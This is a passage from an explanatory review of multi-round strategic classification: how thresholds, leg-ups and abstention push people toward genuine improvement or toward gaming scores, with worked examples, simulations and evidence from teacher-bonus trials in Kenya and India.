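|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all below 5 | none | none | 5 |
| 9 | 3.7 to 9 | none | below 3.7 | 9, or 0 for those who start below 3.7 |
| 11 | 7.8 to 11 | 7 to 7.8 | below 7 | 11, or 0 for those who start below 7.8 |
| 12 | 9.9 to 12 | 8 to 9.9 | below 8 | 0 |
| 21 | none | 17 to 21 | below 17 | 0 |

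No agent games at thresholds below about 10.6. Gaming is worthwhile only for those within 4 points of the threshold, and at these thresholds everyone who is that close does better by improving. Above 10.6, some agents are close enough to fake a single pass but too far away for lasting improvement to repay its cost. They take one reward and then drop out. The general formula for this boundary, without a leg-up, is

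*r*[*c*⁻ − (1 − *β*)*c*⁺] / [*β*(1 − *γ*)*c*⁺*c*⁻].

In the worked example, nobody improves if the threshold is 20 or more. Improvement costs more than gaming in any single round, so it is the better choice only if the agent uses what remains of it later. One later round is enough. A point of improvement replaces a point of gaming now and 0.8 points in the next round. This saves 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.82, slightly more than the 0.8 that improvement costs. But an agent who reaches a threshold above 20 loses more than 4 points before the next round, and making up that loss isn't worthwhile, even by gaming. The remaining improvement then has no value, so the agent compares a cost of 0.8 for improving with 0.5 for gaming, as in a one-round model.

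This upper boundary can fall sharply when the cost of gaming falls. If a point of gaming cost 0.4, a point of improvement would have to replace a point of gaming in three rounds to save at least as much as it cost. An agent who reached the threshold would then need to be within gaming distance of it two rounds later, and agents would no longer improve at thresholds of about 13.9 and above.

### Agents who improve and then fall back

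At a threshold of 12, an agent who starts at 11 behaves honestly at first and then stops.

- In the first round, the agent improves by one point for 0.8 and gains 1.2.
- The attribute then decays from 12 to 9.6. Restoring it honestly would cost 1.92, leaving only 0.08 of the reward. The agent fakes 2.4 points instead, at a cost of 1.2, and gains 0.8.
- The attribute decays to 7.68. Faking a pass would now cost 2.16, so the agent gives up.

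The agent improves in the first round because this makes gaming easier in the second, but it never intends to keep improving. With an attribute of 9.6, gaming once and then giving up is worth 0.8, compared with 0.08 ÷ 0.2 = 0.4 for staying honest for ever.

For any threshold *τ* in this range, an agent who has just let the attribute decay once can expect 10 − 0.8*τ* from staying honest and 2 − 0.1*τ* from gaming once and giving up. The two are equal when *τ* is about 11.4. Below that, agents who improve to reach the threshold keep meeting it honestly, but above it every agent's attribute eventually falls to 0, even though some improve at first. Huang and colleagues find the same pattern in general. It arises because agents who reach a demanding threshold then lose so much of their attribute that improving is no longer worthwhile. A bank that checked only the first round would therefore overestimate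 how much a threshold of 12 encourages improvement.

### Why a low threshold invites gaming when there is a leg-up

Now suppose a yes brings a leg-up of 1.2 points, perhaps because borrowers learn from managing a loan. An agent who keeps getting a yes without effort drifts towards an attribute of *δ*/(1 − *γ*) = 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = 6. At that point they lose 1.2 points each round and gain 1.2 from the leg-up.

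If the bank's threshold is 5, an agent who starts at 0 improves to 4.75 and fakes the remaining quarter of a point. The next round's attribute is 0.8 × 4.75 + 1.2 = 5, exactly enough to pass. From then on the agent passes without any effort, and the attribute rises towards 6.

The agent fakes the last quarter of a point because faking costs 0.125, while improving would cost 0.2 and bring no later benefit. The leg-up already ensures that the agent will pass in every later round, so the agent would not need whatever remained of the extra improvement. Improvement loses its long-run discount at very high thresholds for the same reason.

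Theorem 3.1 generalises this to any threshold below *δ*/(1 − *γ*), a range Huang and colleagues call the leg-up region. Agents who start below some attribute *x*°, which is at or below the threshold, improve to *x*° and game the rest of the way, while those who start between *x*° and the threshold only game. With two levels, this is the only region in which an agent improves and games in the same round.

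The theorem has two conditions. First, the reward must be at least (1 − *β*)*c*⁻*δ*/[(1 − *γ*)(1 − *βγ*)], which is 1.67 in the example, so that the higher level is worth reaching. Second, the cost of gaming must be at least (1 − *βγ*)*c*⁺ and at least *βγc*⁺. The example narrowly misses the second condition, since gaming costs 0.5 and *βγc*⁺ is 0.512, but solving the agent's problem directly gives the same behaviour.

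The gaming does little harm in this case, because the bank wrongly accepts the agent only once and the agent is qualified from the second round onwards. The bank can also prevent the gaming by raising the threshold to 6. An agent who starts at 0 then improves to 6, because the leg-up alone can no longer carry them over the threshold from any lower attribute, and they stay at 6 without further effort.

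The leg-up also makes higher thresholds possible. The boundaries at 10.6, 11.4 and 20 all rise by 6. The highest threshold that an agent starting at 0 will meet honestly rises by less, from 6.9 to 9.6, because the agent must do most of the improving before it receives any leg-up. That is still enough that a threshold of 9 no longer excludes anyone.

### Why retention matters more than patience

The long-run price depends on the product of *β* and *γ*, so raising either from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the price by the same amount. Raising either has a very different effect on the threshold that agents will keep meeting. The table uses the worked example without a leg-up.

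| | Long-run price of improvement | Highest threshold met by agents who start at 0 | Highest threshold that agents keep meeting honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *β* = 0.8, *γ* = 0.8 | 0.288 | 6.9 | 11.4 |
| *β* = 0.9, *γ* = 0.8 | 0.224 | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| *β* = 0.8, *γ* = 0.9 | 0.224 | 8.9 | 22.9 |

An agent who has reached a threshold of *τ* loses (1 − *γ*)*τ* points in each round and pays (1 − *γ*)*c*⁺*τ* to replace them. With a retention factor of 0.8, this upkeep is 0.16*τ*, which equals the whole reward at a threshold of 12.5. Above that threshold the agent would lose money in every round, so staying there is not worthwhile however patient the agent is. Raising the retention factor to 0.9 halves the upkeep, so it equals the reward only at a threshold of 25.

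Huang and colleagues make the same comparison using the two boundaries in Theorem 3.2. As *γ* approaches 1, both boundaries grow without limit, and the region in which agents only game disappears. As *β* approaches 1, Huang and colleagues report a finite limit of *r*/[(1 − *γ*)*c*⁺], or 12.5 in the worked example. Their formulas give this limit for the lower boundary but leave the upper one at 20. Either way, greater patience alone cannot remove the region in which agents only game.

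In their simulations, too, raising retention increased improvement more than raising the discount factor did. They drew starting attributes from American credit scores, set *c*⁺ to 1 and *c*⁻ to 0.5, and computed the share of agents' effort that went into improvement over 20 rounds. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a retention factor of 0.9, agents put all their effort into improvement. With retention factors of 0.7 and 0.8, the share settled between 0.1 and 0.4. When they held retention at 0.7 and raised the discount factor to 0.9, the share settled at only about 0.15.

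Some of the other simulation results conflict with Proposition 2.1. Huang and colleagues report that agents with retention factors of 0.4 and 0.5 alternated between pure improvement and pure gaming. The long-run cost of improvement for these agents is 0.68 and 0.60 respectively, above the 0.5 cost of gaming, so a far-sighted agent should never improve. The conflict may arise because the share of effort is undefined when an agent does nothing, and the program may have recorded such rounds as pure improvement. The figures for low retention are therefore weak evidence about behaviour, but the comparison between patience and retention does not depend on them.

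### When agents cannot be sure of passing

In the model so far, agents know exactly which scores will pass. Huang and colleagues' companion paper, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, makes the decisions random. A higher score makes promotion more likely, and the classifier is most likely to leave agents where they are when its predictions about them are least certain.

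As in the one-round models, an agent who considers only the current round never improves. The companion paper compares an agent who never games with one who never improves, each choosing the effort that is best for the current round. The agent who never improves ends up with an attribute of 0. Huang and colleagues prove that never gaming can also give a higher average payoff than never improving, if the steps between thresholds are small enough and gaming is not too easy. The paper does not solve the far-sighted agent's problem, and this result does not establish that such an agent would never game, since the agent could switch between the two actions.

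In one experiment, a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error, was trained to choose any combination of improvement and gaming over 2,500 rounds. The policy it learned sometimes put more effort into improvement than into gaming even when improvement cost more, especially if the thresholds were close together.

In another simulation, agents improved in a randomly chosen share of rounds and gamed in the rest. When that share was below about a tenth, the decision maker's accuracy was lower than when agents only gamed. The occasional improvement raised agents' attributes just enough for them to reach more levels, where they also gamed.

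## Designing a sequence of levels that rewards improvement

A decision maker who knows how far-sighted agents respond can choose thresholds that make honesty their best plan. But a single threshold can motivate only limited improvement. In the worked example, an agent who starts with an attribute of 0 will improve to meet a threshold of 6.9 but not a higher one. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, Huang and colleagues look for a series of thresholds that leads agents to improve more.

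### The decision maker's problem

The decision maker has a target attribute *M* and a fixed reward *r* for each level climbed. It wants the fewest levels that meet three conditions, whatever attribute agents start with:

- No agent ever games.
- Every agent's attribute ends up at *M* or above.
- Every agent eventually reaches the top level and stays there.

The first condition also guarantees accuracy. If nobody games, an agent's score equals their attribute, so every decision is correct.

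Suppose the bank in the worked example sets two thresholds, 5 and 10, and there is no leg-up. An agent receives 2 per round at level 2 and 4 per round at level 3. The discount factor *β* and the retention factor *γ* are again 0.8. The table shows the best plan for an agent who starts at 0.

| Round | Attribute at the start | Points of improvement | Cost | Reward | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
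| 1 | 0 | 5 | 4.0 | 2 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 4 | −0.8 |
| 3 onwards | 8 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 | 2.4 |

This plan is worth 5.04 to the agent with later rounds discounted, compared with 2.8 for stopping at level 2. No plan that includes gaming is worth more. Agents who start with a higher attribute also end up at 10, so this short sequence of levels meets all three conditions for a target of 10.

Agents raise their attribute further with the second threshold because it adds a second reward. They would reach the same attribute with a single threshold of 10 and a reward of 4 per round. The decision maker can't offer this because the reward per level is fixed, so the only way to raise the top reward is to add levels.

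### The ceiling without a leg-up

Adding levels doesn't raise the attainable attribute for ever. Theorem 4.1 in Huang and colleagues states that without a leg-up, no series of thresholds works if the target is at least

*r* / [(1 − *β*)(1 − *γ*)²*c*⁺],

where *c*⁺ is the cost of a point of improvement. In the worked example this is 312.5.

In the proof, an agent at the top level, where the threshold is *μ*, can either restore their attribute to *μ* each round or let it slip once to *γμ* and hold it there. Slipping saves (1 − *γ*)²*c*⁺*μ* each round, because a lower attribute loses fewer points. At worst, the agent then falls one level per round and loses *r*, then 2*r*, then 3*r* and so on. If *μ* is above the limit, the saving outweighs even this loss, so the agent lets the attribute slip.

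The true ceiling is much lower, because an agent can also skip one round of improvement, fall one level, and return to the top in the next round. This saves (1 − *γ*)(1 − *βγ*)*c*⁺*μ* and loses only one level's reward for one round, *r*. In the worked example, the saving is 0.0576*μ* and the loss is 2, so agents will skip rounds at any top threshold above 34.7. Even for agents who value the future as much as the present, the ceiling is 62.5, whereas the bound in Theorem 4.1 grows without limit as agents become more patient.

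A ladder is therefore a weak way to keep agents at a high attribute by reward alone. An agent who slips loses only one step of the reward, rather than the whole reward for that round, as happens with a single threshold. In the worked example, a single threshold with a reward of 20 per round could lead agents from 0 to an attribute of 69, twice what any ladder with steps of 2 could sustain.

### Evenly spaced thresholds with a leg-up

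A leg-up that grows with each level changes this result, because it can replace the points that agents lose. An agent who stays at level *l* without making any effort drifts towards an attribute of *δ*(*l* − 1)/(1 − *γ*), where the leg-up exactly offsets the decay. Huang and colleagues propose using these attributes as the thresholds:

*μ<sub>l</sub>* = *δ*(*l* − 1)/(1 − *γ*).

The statement of their Theorem 4.2 has *l* instead of *l* − 1, but the proof uses the version given here, which correctly sets the entry level's threshold at 0. The table applies this version to the worked example with a leg-up of 1.2 points per level.

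| Level | Threshold | Points lost per round | Leg-up per round | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 18 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 6 |

An agent improves by 6 points to reach each new level and keeps that improvement without further effort. Each step costs 4.8 once and raises the reward by 2 in the current round and every later one, which is worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10, so the agent keeps climbing. Reaching a target of *M* takes (1 − *γ*)*M*/*δ* levels, rounded up, plus the entry level, which comes to 18 levels for a target of 100.

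The spacing explains why the reward has a minimum. Each step costs the agent *c*⁺*δ*/(1 − *γ*) and is worth *r*/(1 − *β*), so climbing pays only if

*r* ≥ (1 − *β*)*c*⁺*δ*/(1 − *γ*).

In this example, the minimum reward is 0.96. If a decision maker offered less and made the steps smaller, agents would fake the last part of a step and rely on the leg-up afterwards. No design works for any target when the reward is below the minimum (Theorem 4.2). A stronger leg-up raises the minimum. With a leg-up of 3 points per level, the steps would have to be 15 points apart and the minimum reward would be 2.4, so the bank's reward of 2 would be too small.

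The theorem also requires gaming to be costly enough. In the worked example, the evenly spaced thresholds are guaranteed to work if gaming costs at least 0.38 per point. No design can work if gaming costs less than 0.288 per point, which is the long-run cost of improvement. The theorem doesn't settle what happens between these two values. The gaming cost that guarantees success is always less than twice the cost below which no design can work.

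Huang and colleagues prove that no shorter ladder meets the target if the reward is exactly the minimum. A larger reward allows somewhat wider steps, but agents must then make an effort in every round to stay at the top. By the same argument about skipping a round, the top threshold in the worked example can be at most 48 points above the attribute that the leg-up sustains. For a target of 500, the evenly spaced ladder needs 85 levels, and any ladder needs at least 77.

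According to the theorem, agents can reach any target, however high, without gaming, but this depends on a leg-up that keeps growing. At the top of the 85-level ladder, each agent would gain about 101 points per round from the leg-up and receive a reward of 168. A teacher's extra attention or a borrower's experience with loans is unlikely to grow like that.

When the leg-up levels off, Huang and colleagues' guarantee covers only targets below the largest leg-up divided by 1 − *γ*. In the worked example, the guarantee would cover only targets below 30 if the leg-up never exceeded 6 points per round. Agents can go somewhat further by making an effort in every round, although Huang and colleagues describe the bound as the limit of what the design can achieve. For example, the ladder with thresholds of 5 and 10 has no leg-up at all and still holds agents at 10.

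### Building a ladder one level at a time

Theorem 4.2 doesn't provide a sequence of levels when there is no leg-up. For this case and others, Huang and colleagues offer a greedy algorithm that sets each threshold as high as possible before moving to the next.

1. Set the entry level's threshold at 0.
2. Choose a range in which to search for the next threshold. The range starts at the previous threshold, or at the attribute that the new level's leg-up would sustain if that is higher.
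3. Try the middle of the range as the top threshold, and compute the agent's best long-run plan.
4. Accept this candidate if an agent who has just reached the level below would improve all the way to it without gaming, and would then keep improving to stay there. Search the upper half of the range after a success and the lower half after a failure, until the range is very small.
5. Add the highest threshold that passed and return to step 2. Stop when the agent's attribute reaches the target or no candidate passes.

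To find the agent's plan in step 3, the algorithm first guesses how much each combination of level and attribute is worth. It then repeatedly updates these guesses using the rewards and costs of the agent's possible actions, until the values stop changing.

In the worked example without a leg-up, the first two thresholds would be about 6.9 and 13.9. Each level adds a reward of 2, and holding an extra point costs 0.288 per round in the long run, so each step can be at most 2 / 0.288 ≈ 6.9 points.

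Huang and colleagues prove that any ladder the algorithm returns meets the three conditions for targets up to its top threshold. It may not be the best ladder, since a very high early threshold can leave less room for later ones. They saw evidence of this when raising the cost of gaming sometimes lowered the highest attribute the algorithm could reach, even though a ladder that deters gaming at one cost also deters it at any higher cost.

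The best thresholds found by the algorithm also depend on agents' circumstances. They rise and spread further apart when agents retain more of their attribute, and they have to fall when improvement is harder.

### Four simulated cases

A real decision maker might accept some gaming in return for better results elsewhere. Huang and colleagues therefore simulated one that can choose the reward as well as the thresholds and has no absolute ban on gaming. Its utility in each round is the sum of three parts:

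- 1 if the decision matches the agent's true attribute
- 5 for each point of the attribute
- minus 0.01 times the reward rate times the agent's level.

The starting attributes come from American credit scores, rescaled from 0 to 10. Everything else in the simulation is assumed, including the costs, the values *β* = *γ* = 0.8 and a leg-up of 0.01. A search program tried designs with two to eight levels and moved towards those with higher utility.

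| Cost of improvement | Cost of gaming | Long-run price of improvement | Levels | Reward per level | Top threshold | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.288 | 6 | 1.80 | 10.76 | 630.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 7 | 2.51 | 11.92 | 629.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.288 | 2 | 4.48 | 11.98 | 628.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 8 | 0.63 | 7.98 | 107.9 |

In the first three cases, an agent who started at 0 improved in every round until reaching the top. In the fourth, gaming took less effort than improving, even over the long run, so no design could lead anyone to improve. The agent gamed as far as level 5 and stayed there.

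The results give little support for having many levels. A single threshold with a large reward achieved almost the same utility in the third case as six levels did in the first, even though gaming was much easier in the third. This fits the earlier comparison between a ladder and a single threshold with the same top reward. The leg-up was also so small that a ladder's main advantage had little chance to appear.

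The utility measure also gives honesty little direct weight. An attribute of 10 adds 50 per round, while a correct decision adds 1. The search therefore favoured honest agents mainly because gaming would have left their attributes low.

In another simulation, an agent reached the top level mostly by gaming. The leg-up was 0.8, each level added a reward of 1, and the five thresholds were 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16. The cost of gaming was 0.365 per point, just above the long-run cost of improvement, 0.36, but below the 0.475 that Theorem 4.2 requires.

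The agent gamed its way to the top in four rounds. By then the leg-up had raised its attribute to only about 6.6, far below the threshold of 16. For the next few rounds it alternated between dropping a level and gaming its way back, while its attribute continued to grow. In round nine, it improved to 16 and stayed at the top honestly. The ladder brought the agent to the target attribute, but only after a series of wrong promotions, which in practice would go to people who could not yet do the job.

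### Errors that break the design

The decision maker has to estimate agents' costs, patience and retention. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of errors in these estimates using the first case in the table above. They computed the best design for an incorrect value, then simulated agents who responded according to the true one.

| Error | Loss of utility | Gaming at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Retention factor 10% too high | 82.4% | 100% |
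| Discount factor 10% too high | 32.8% | 28% |
| Cost of improvement 30% too low | 15.2% | 99% |
| Cost of gaming 30% too high | 12.0% | 0% |
| Retention factor 10% too low | 0.4% | 0% |
| Leg-up 30% too high or too low | 0% | 0% |

A small error in estimating the retention factor causes a proportionally larger error in predicting how much agents lose. If the decision maker believes that agents retain 88% of their attribute each round but they actually retain 80%, it expects them to lose 12% when they lose 20%. Staying at the top then takes two-thirds more effort than the decision maker planned for, and agents go back to gaming.

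The direction of an error matters because the best design demands almost as much as agents will accept. If the decision maker underestimates retention or patience, or overestimates the cost of improvement, it sets the thresholds a little too low and loses at most 0.4% of its utility in these tests, so Huang and colleagues recommend erring in that direction. They also report results for estimates of the retention and discount factors that are 30% too high, but both estimates would be 1.04, and the model requires values below 1.

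The result for the leg-up is much less reassuring than it looks, because the true leg-up was 0.01 and a 30% error changed it by only 0.003 points. Errors matter more when the ladder depends on the leg-up. If the bank in the worked example believed the leg-up was 1 point per level when it was really 1.2, it would set the first threshold at 5 instead of 6, and agents would fake the last quarter of a point. If it overestimated the leg-up, it would set the thresholds too high, and agents would have to make an effort in every round to keep their level, with more effort needed at higher levels.

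### Letting the classifier abstain

On these ladders, an agent whose score falls between two thresholds stays at the same level. In effect, the classifier abstains, meaning it does not decide whether the agent should move up or down. Classifiers usually abstain when a prediction is uncertain, for example so that a person can examine the case.

*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies abstention in a one-round model where agents can only game. The decision maker incurs a penalty whenever it abstains, and agents benefit only from a definite yes. For any given classifier, the option to abstain cannot hurt a decision maker who uses it well, because never abstaining is still a choice. The paper also shows that a decision maker who expects gaming should abstain at least as much as one who does not.

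In the main example, scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2 and agents are qualified if their true score is at least 0. The classifier accepts scores of 0 or more, but can abstain on scores close to 0. The table shows what happens if agents are willing to fake up to 1 point.

| Rule | Wrong decisions | No decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept from 0, never abstain | 25% | 0% |
| Accept from 0, abstain within 0.5 of it | 12.5% | 0% |
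| Accept from 0, abstain within 1 of it | 0% | 25% |
| Accept from 1, never abstain | 0% | 0% |

If abstaining is less than half as bad as an error, the decision maker should abstain on scores within 1 point of 0. No unqualified agent can then fake a high enough score to be accepted. If abstaining is worse than that, the decision maker should abstain only on scores within half a point of 0. It then never has to abstain, because everyone close enough to 0 to be in doubt fakes a higher score.

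Alkarmi and colleagues don't consider the option in the last row, since they keep the classifier fixed. That option achieves a perfect result without abstaining. Abstention helps in this example because it makes up for a threshold that is too low. Abstention would be more useful to a decision maker who cannot change the classifier, such as a firm that bought its screening software.

Huang and colleagues tested whether abstention also helps on a ladder by removing the option to stay at the same level. Agents then had to earn a promotion in every round or drop a level. At gaming costs between about 0.3 and 0.4 per point, all agents gamed under this two-way rule, and none did when they could stay. Above 0.5, the two designs performed equally well.

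The reported utilities make this contrast hard to interpret. The two-way rule scored about 769 and the ladder with the stay option about 783, a difference of less than 2%. But agents who only game should lose nearly all their attribute and leave the decision maker with very low utility, as in the fourth case above. Both figures are well above the 628.8 in the third case, which has the same costs as one of these tests. The option to stay may well discourage gaming, but these figures don't show how much utility it adds.

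### When results are random

Huang and colleagues' companion paper, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, combines abstention with random results and includes no leg-up. The classifier first estimates the probability that an agent meets a level's standard. If the estimate is 90%, for example, the agent has about a 58% chance of promotion, a 6% chance of demotion and a 36% chance of staying put.

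Each level has a range of attributes within which an agent who considers only the current round will make an effort. Agents in this range raise their score to its upper end, and those below it do nothing. Huang and colleagues use these ranges to define "incremental thresholds", which meet three conditions for agents who never game:

- An agent with an attribute of 0 makes an effort at the entry level.
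- The attribute that agents aim for rises from each level to the next.
- After an agent's attribute decays, it is still high enough for the agent to make an effort at whichever level they are on next.

An algorithm builds such a ladder by adding equally spaced thresholds until the last condition fails. It must fail eventually, because a higher attribute loses more points per round but the range in which agents make an effort does not widen. For example, if agents make an effort when they are up to 1 point below a threshold, aim for half a point above it, and retain 90% of their attribute each round, no threshold can be higher than 14.5.

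Three theorems describe how agents who never game fare on such a ladder, compared with agents who never improve.

By Theorem 4.1, agents who never game spend most of their time at or near the top level, while agents who never improve stay close to the highest level worth gaming for when an agent's attribute is 0. Agents who never game therefore do better if the sequence of levels extends far enough beyond that point.

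By Theorem 4.2, agents who never game keep an average attribute of at least *γ* times the lowest attribute they aim for at any level.

Theorem 4.3 gives a distance between thresholds below which people who never game are guaranteed to do at least as well as they would by gaming. This distance shrinks as gaming gets easier relative to improvement, and if gaming is easy enough, no distance satisfies the condition. A large reward also makes the condition harder to meet.

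Honesty again has the advantage because agents retain most of the attribute they build. In the main simulation, they keep 90% of it each round, improvement costs 0.80 per point and gaming costs 0.75. Maintaining an attribute of 3 therefore costs 0.24 per round, whereas faking a score of 3 from an attribute of 0 costs 2.25. With the top threshold fixed at 3, honest agents earned more once the ladder had about three levels, or seven under a form of abstention that reacts more sharply to uncertainty. The simulation is a much easier test than the worked example because its per-point costs of improvement and gaming are nearly equal, whereas in the worked example improvement costs 0.8 and gaming 0.5.

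In the simulation, mixing a little improvement into gaming lowered accuracy, but agents who improved in more than about 40% of rounds spent most of their time at the top level. A decision maker who introduced a sequence of levels might therefore see accuracy fall at first and abandon a design that would have worked once agents improved more often.

Small steps can also make the decision maker's classifications less accurate. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with a reinforcement-learning program, dividing the same range into more levels encouraged improvement but generally reduced accuracy, because the classifier was less certain which side of a threshold an agent was on. The spacing that best encourages improvement may therefore be too fine for accurate decisions.

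Huang and colleagues name the focus on short-sighted policies as a major limitation. The theorems for ladders without randomness cover far-sighted agents, but no theorem yet covers far-sighted agents whose results are random.

### Agents who differ and rules that change

Both papers assume that all agents face the same known costs and lose their attributes at the same rate. Real agents differ, and a ladder that suits one group can lead another to game. With a leg-up of 1.2 and thresholds of 6, 12, 18 and so on, Theorem 4.2 guarantees honesty for agents whose cost of improvement is at most about 1.05 per point. Agents whose cost is above 1.39 will never improve, because their long-run cost of improvement exceeds their cost of gaming. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their model could disadvantage groups with high costs of effort. Their conditions require that everyone reach the same long-run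 result regardless of starting attribute, but this helps only agents whose costs match the design.

The tests of estimation errors also suggest that if a ladder assumes everyone retains 88%, an agent who retains 80% will game, even if 88% is the correct average. A decision maker who cannot offer separate ladders would have to design for agents who forget quickly and accept a lower target for everyone else.

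Both models also reduce each agent to one score, which improvement and gaming raise equally. Huang and colleagues argue that their main ideas extend to several attributes, but they don't solve the design problem for that case. The problem could be easier there, since the student in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example chooses to study when an hour of studying raises two scores that the student would have to game separately. A ladder that tested several things at each level might therefore need a smaller reward, or still work when gaming takes less effort.

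The thresholds also have to stay fixed while agents move up the levels. Agents put effort into improving in early rounds because they trust that later rewards will follow, and frequent retraining would undermine that trust. Those rewards are also hard to guarantee when places are limited, because the design problem requires every agent to reach the top level. A bank might be able to give every borrower its best loan terms, but an employer cannot promote everyone to the most senior post.

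## Evidence on how people respond, from schools, public programmes and experiments

The 2026 papers test their designs on simulated agents, so they cannot show whether real people respond as the models assume. Economists have studied how people respond to scores in schools and public programmes. In two large trials, one in Kenya and one in India, teachers could earn prizes or bonuses if their pupils did well in tests. The teachers are the agents, the test results are the feature and the pupils' learning is the attribute. Better teaching counts as improvement, while coaching pupils in exam technique counts as gaming if they learn nothing else from it.

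### How an unrewarded test separates the two responses

Suppose better teaching adds *a* points to pupils' results and coaching adds *g* points. The rewarded test shows a gain of *a* + *g*, and nobody can tell from that test alone how much is learning. If coaching for that test does not help on a second, unrewarded test of the same material, the second test shows a gain of only *a*, which is the improvement. Subtracting this from the gain on the rewarded test gives *g*, the part due to gaming.

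This works only if the second test has a different format, because pupils who have learned never to leave a multiple-choice question blank will do better on any multiple-choice test. The comparison also needs similar schools without rewards, because pupils normally make some progress anyway, so both trials chose at random which schools got rewards.

The trials measure gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of 0.1 moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

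### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 low-scoring primary schools in western Kenya. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch aid organisation offered prizes to teachers in 50 of them. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, were worth between 21% and 43% of a typical monthly salary. They went to teachers at the schools with the best average district exam results or the largest improvement.

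The organisation gave absent pupils a very low score to discourage schools from keeping weak pupils away from the exams. In most subjects this score was 15 out of 100, while a pupil who guessed every answer could expect about 25. Teachers could therefore raise the average just by persuading more pupils to turn up.

In the second year, prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the other schools on the formula that determined the prizes. About two-thirds of this gain came from higher exam attendance. The dropout rate did not change.

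The rest of the gain came from better answers. Among pupils who took the district exams, scores were 0.14 standard deviations higher in the prize schools. On a separate exam that did not count towards the prizes, the estimated difference was −0.02. Most questions on that exam required a written answer, while the district exams were almost entirely multiple-choice. In the first year, when both exams were multiple-choice, the estimated gain was about 0.05 on both.

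Teachers' behaviour also suggests gaming. They were no more likely to be at school or to set homework, but headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions. Still, the results do not rule out some improvement. The difference between the gains on the two exams is not statistically significant, and the margin of error allows for a true gain of about 0.1 on the unrewarded exam.

The prize schools' advantage on the formula and their higher exam attendance almost disappeared in the year after the prizes ended. This fits the models' assumption that gaming has no lasting effect, since persuading a pupil to take one exam does not raise next year's score. It is less clear whether any learning lasted. The estimated gain in exam scores fell from 0.14 to 0.08, but Glewwe and colleagues could not rule out that pupils had kept all of the gain or none of it.

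The programme's short duration may have encouraged gaming. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a permanent programme might have led teachers to invest more in long-run learning. Similarly, in Harris and colleagues' model, a student has less reason to study as the end of the course approaches. But Kenyan teachers often change schools, so even a permanent programme might not have made them plan far ahead.

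Glewwe and colleagues review American studies with further examples of gaming. Koretz estimated that a Kentucky programme of rewards for teachers raised scores on the rewarded test by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, but had much smaller effects on another test. Some school districts in Virginia served higher-calorie lunches on the days of important tests. In Chicago, an estimated 4% to 5% of elementary school teachers helped their pupils cheat.

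### Bonuses for teachers in India

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found much broader gains in an experiment across 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus based on their own pupils' progress in maths and language. In another 100, all teachers received the same bonus based on the whole school's progress. The remaining 100 had no bonuses. Teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point rise in average scores, though in the first year the first five points did not count. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary.

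After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language. They also scored higher in two subjects that carried no bonus, by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies. A gain in an unrewarded subject is strong evidence of learning, because coaching for a maths test should not help much with science.

The rewarded tests also contained questions designed to detect coaching. Some tested a familiar idea in an unfamiliar way, and pupils in the bonus schools gained about as much on these as on standard textbook exercises. They also gained on questions that had not appeared in any earlier test and on questions that were not multiple-choice.

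Muralidharan and Sundararaman then examined why science and social studies scores had risen. Once they accounted for pupils' progress in maths and language, the bonus schools had almost no further advantage in these subjects. Pupils who had become better at maths, and especially at reading, seem to have found science and social studies easier. Teachers had probably not changed how they taught them.

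### Why the two trials differ

Muralidharan and Sundararaman argue that rewards are less likely to crowd out good teaching when teachers are doing little to begin with. An earlier survey had found that a quarter of Indian teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, an agent has a fixed budget of effort, so an hour more of coaching means an hour less of teaching, but teachers with time to spare can do more of both.

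In interviews over five years, 35% of the Indian teachers with individual bonuses mentioned setting extra homework, compared with 12% of those without bonuses, and 29% mentioned giving practice tests, compared with 10%. But spare time cannot fully explain why the two trials differ, because about 20% of the Kenyan teachers were also absent on any given day.

The Indian tests were harder to game. At most 43% of the questions on any test were multiple-choice, and outside teams supervised and marked the tests. A pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress, so persuading weak pupils to attend could not raise the average as easily as in Kenya. Some cheating still occurred, and the organisers disqualified the teachers or schools involved in two cases in the second year.

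These differences fit the one-round models, in which people choose between improving and gaming based on how much each unit of effort adds to their score. They are not evidence on whether repeated decisions encourage improvement. A teacher whose pupils move to a colleague's class after a year earns no further bonus from what those pupils remember. The Indian bonuses therefore seem to have encouraged improvement without the long-run advantage that Huang and colleagues' design relies on.

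### Five years of bonuses

In *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan (2011) followed the Indian schools for five years. After the third year, a lottery selected half the schools in each bonus group to continue. One group of pupils therefore spent all five years of primary school with teachers who could earn bonuses. The table shows the gains in both countries, in standard deviations.

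| | Rewarded tests | Unrewarded tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, second year | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| India, all bonuses, two years | maths 0.27, language 0.17 | science 0.11, social studies 0.18 |
| India, individual bonuses, five years | maths 0.54, language 0.35 | science 0.52, social studies 0.30 |
| India, group bonuses, five years | maths 0.12, language 0.14 | science 0.16, social studies 0.09 |

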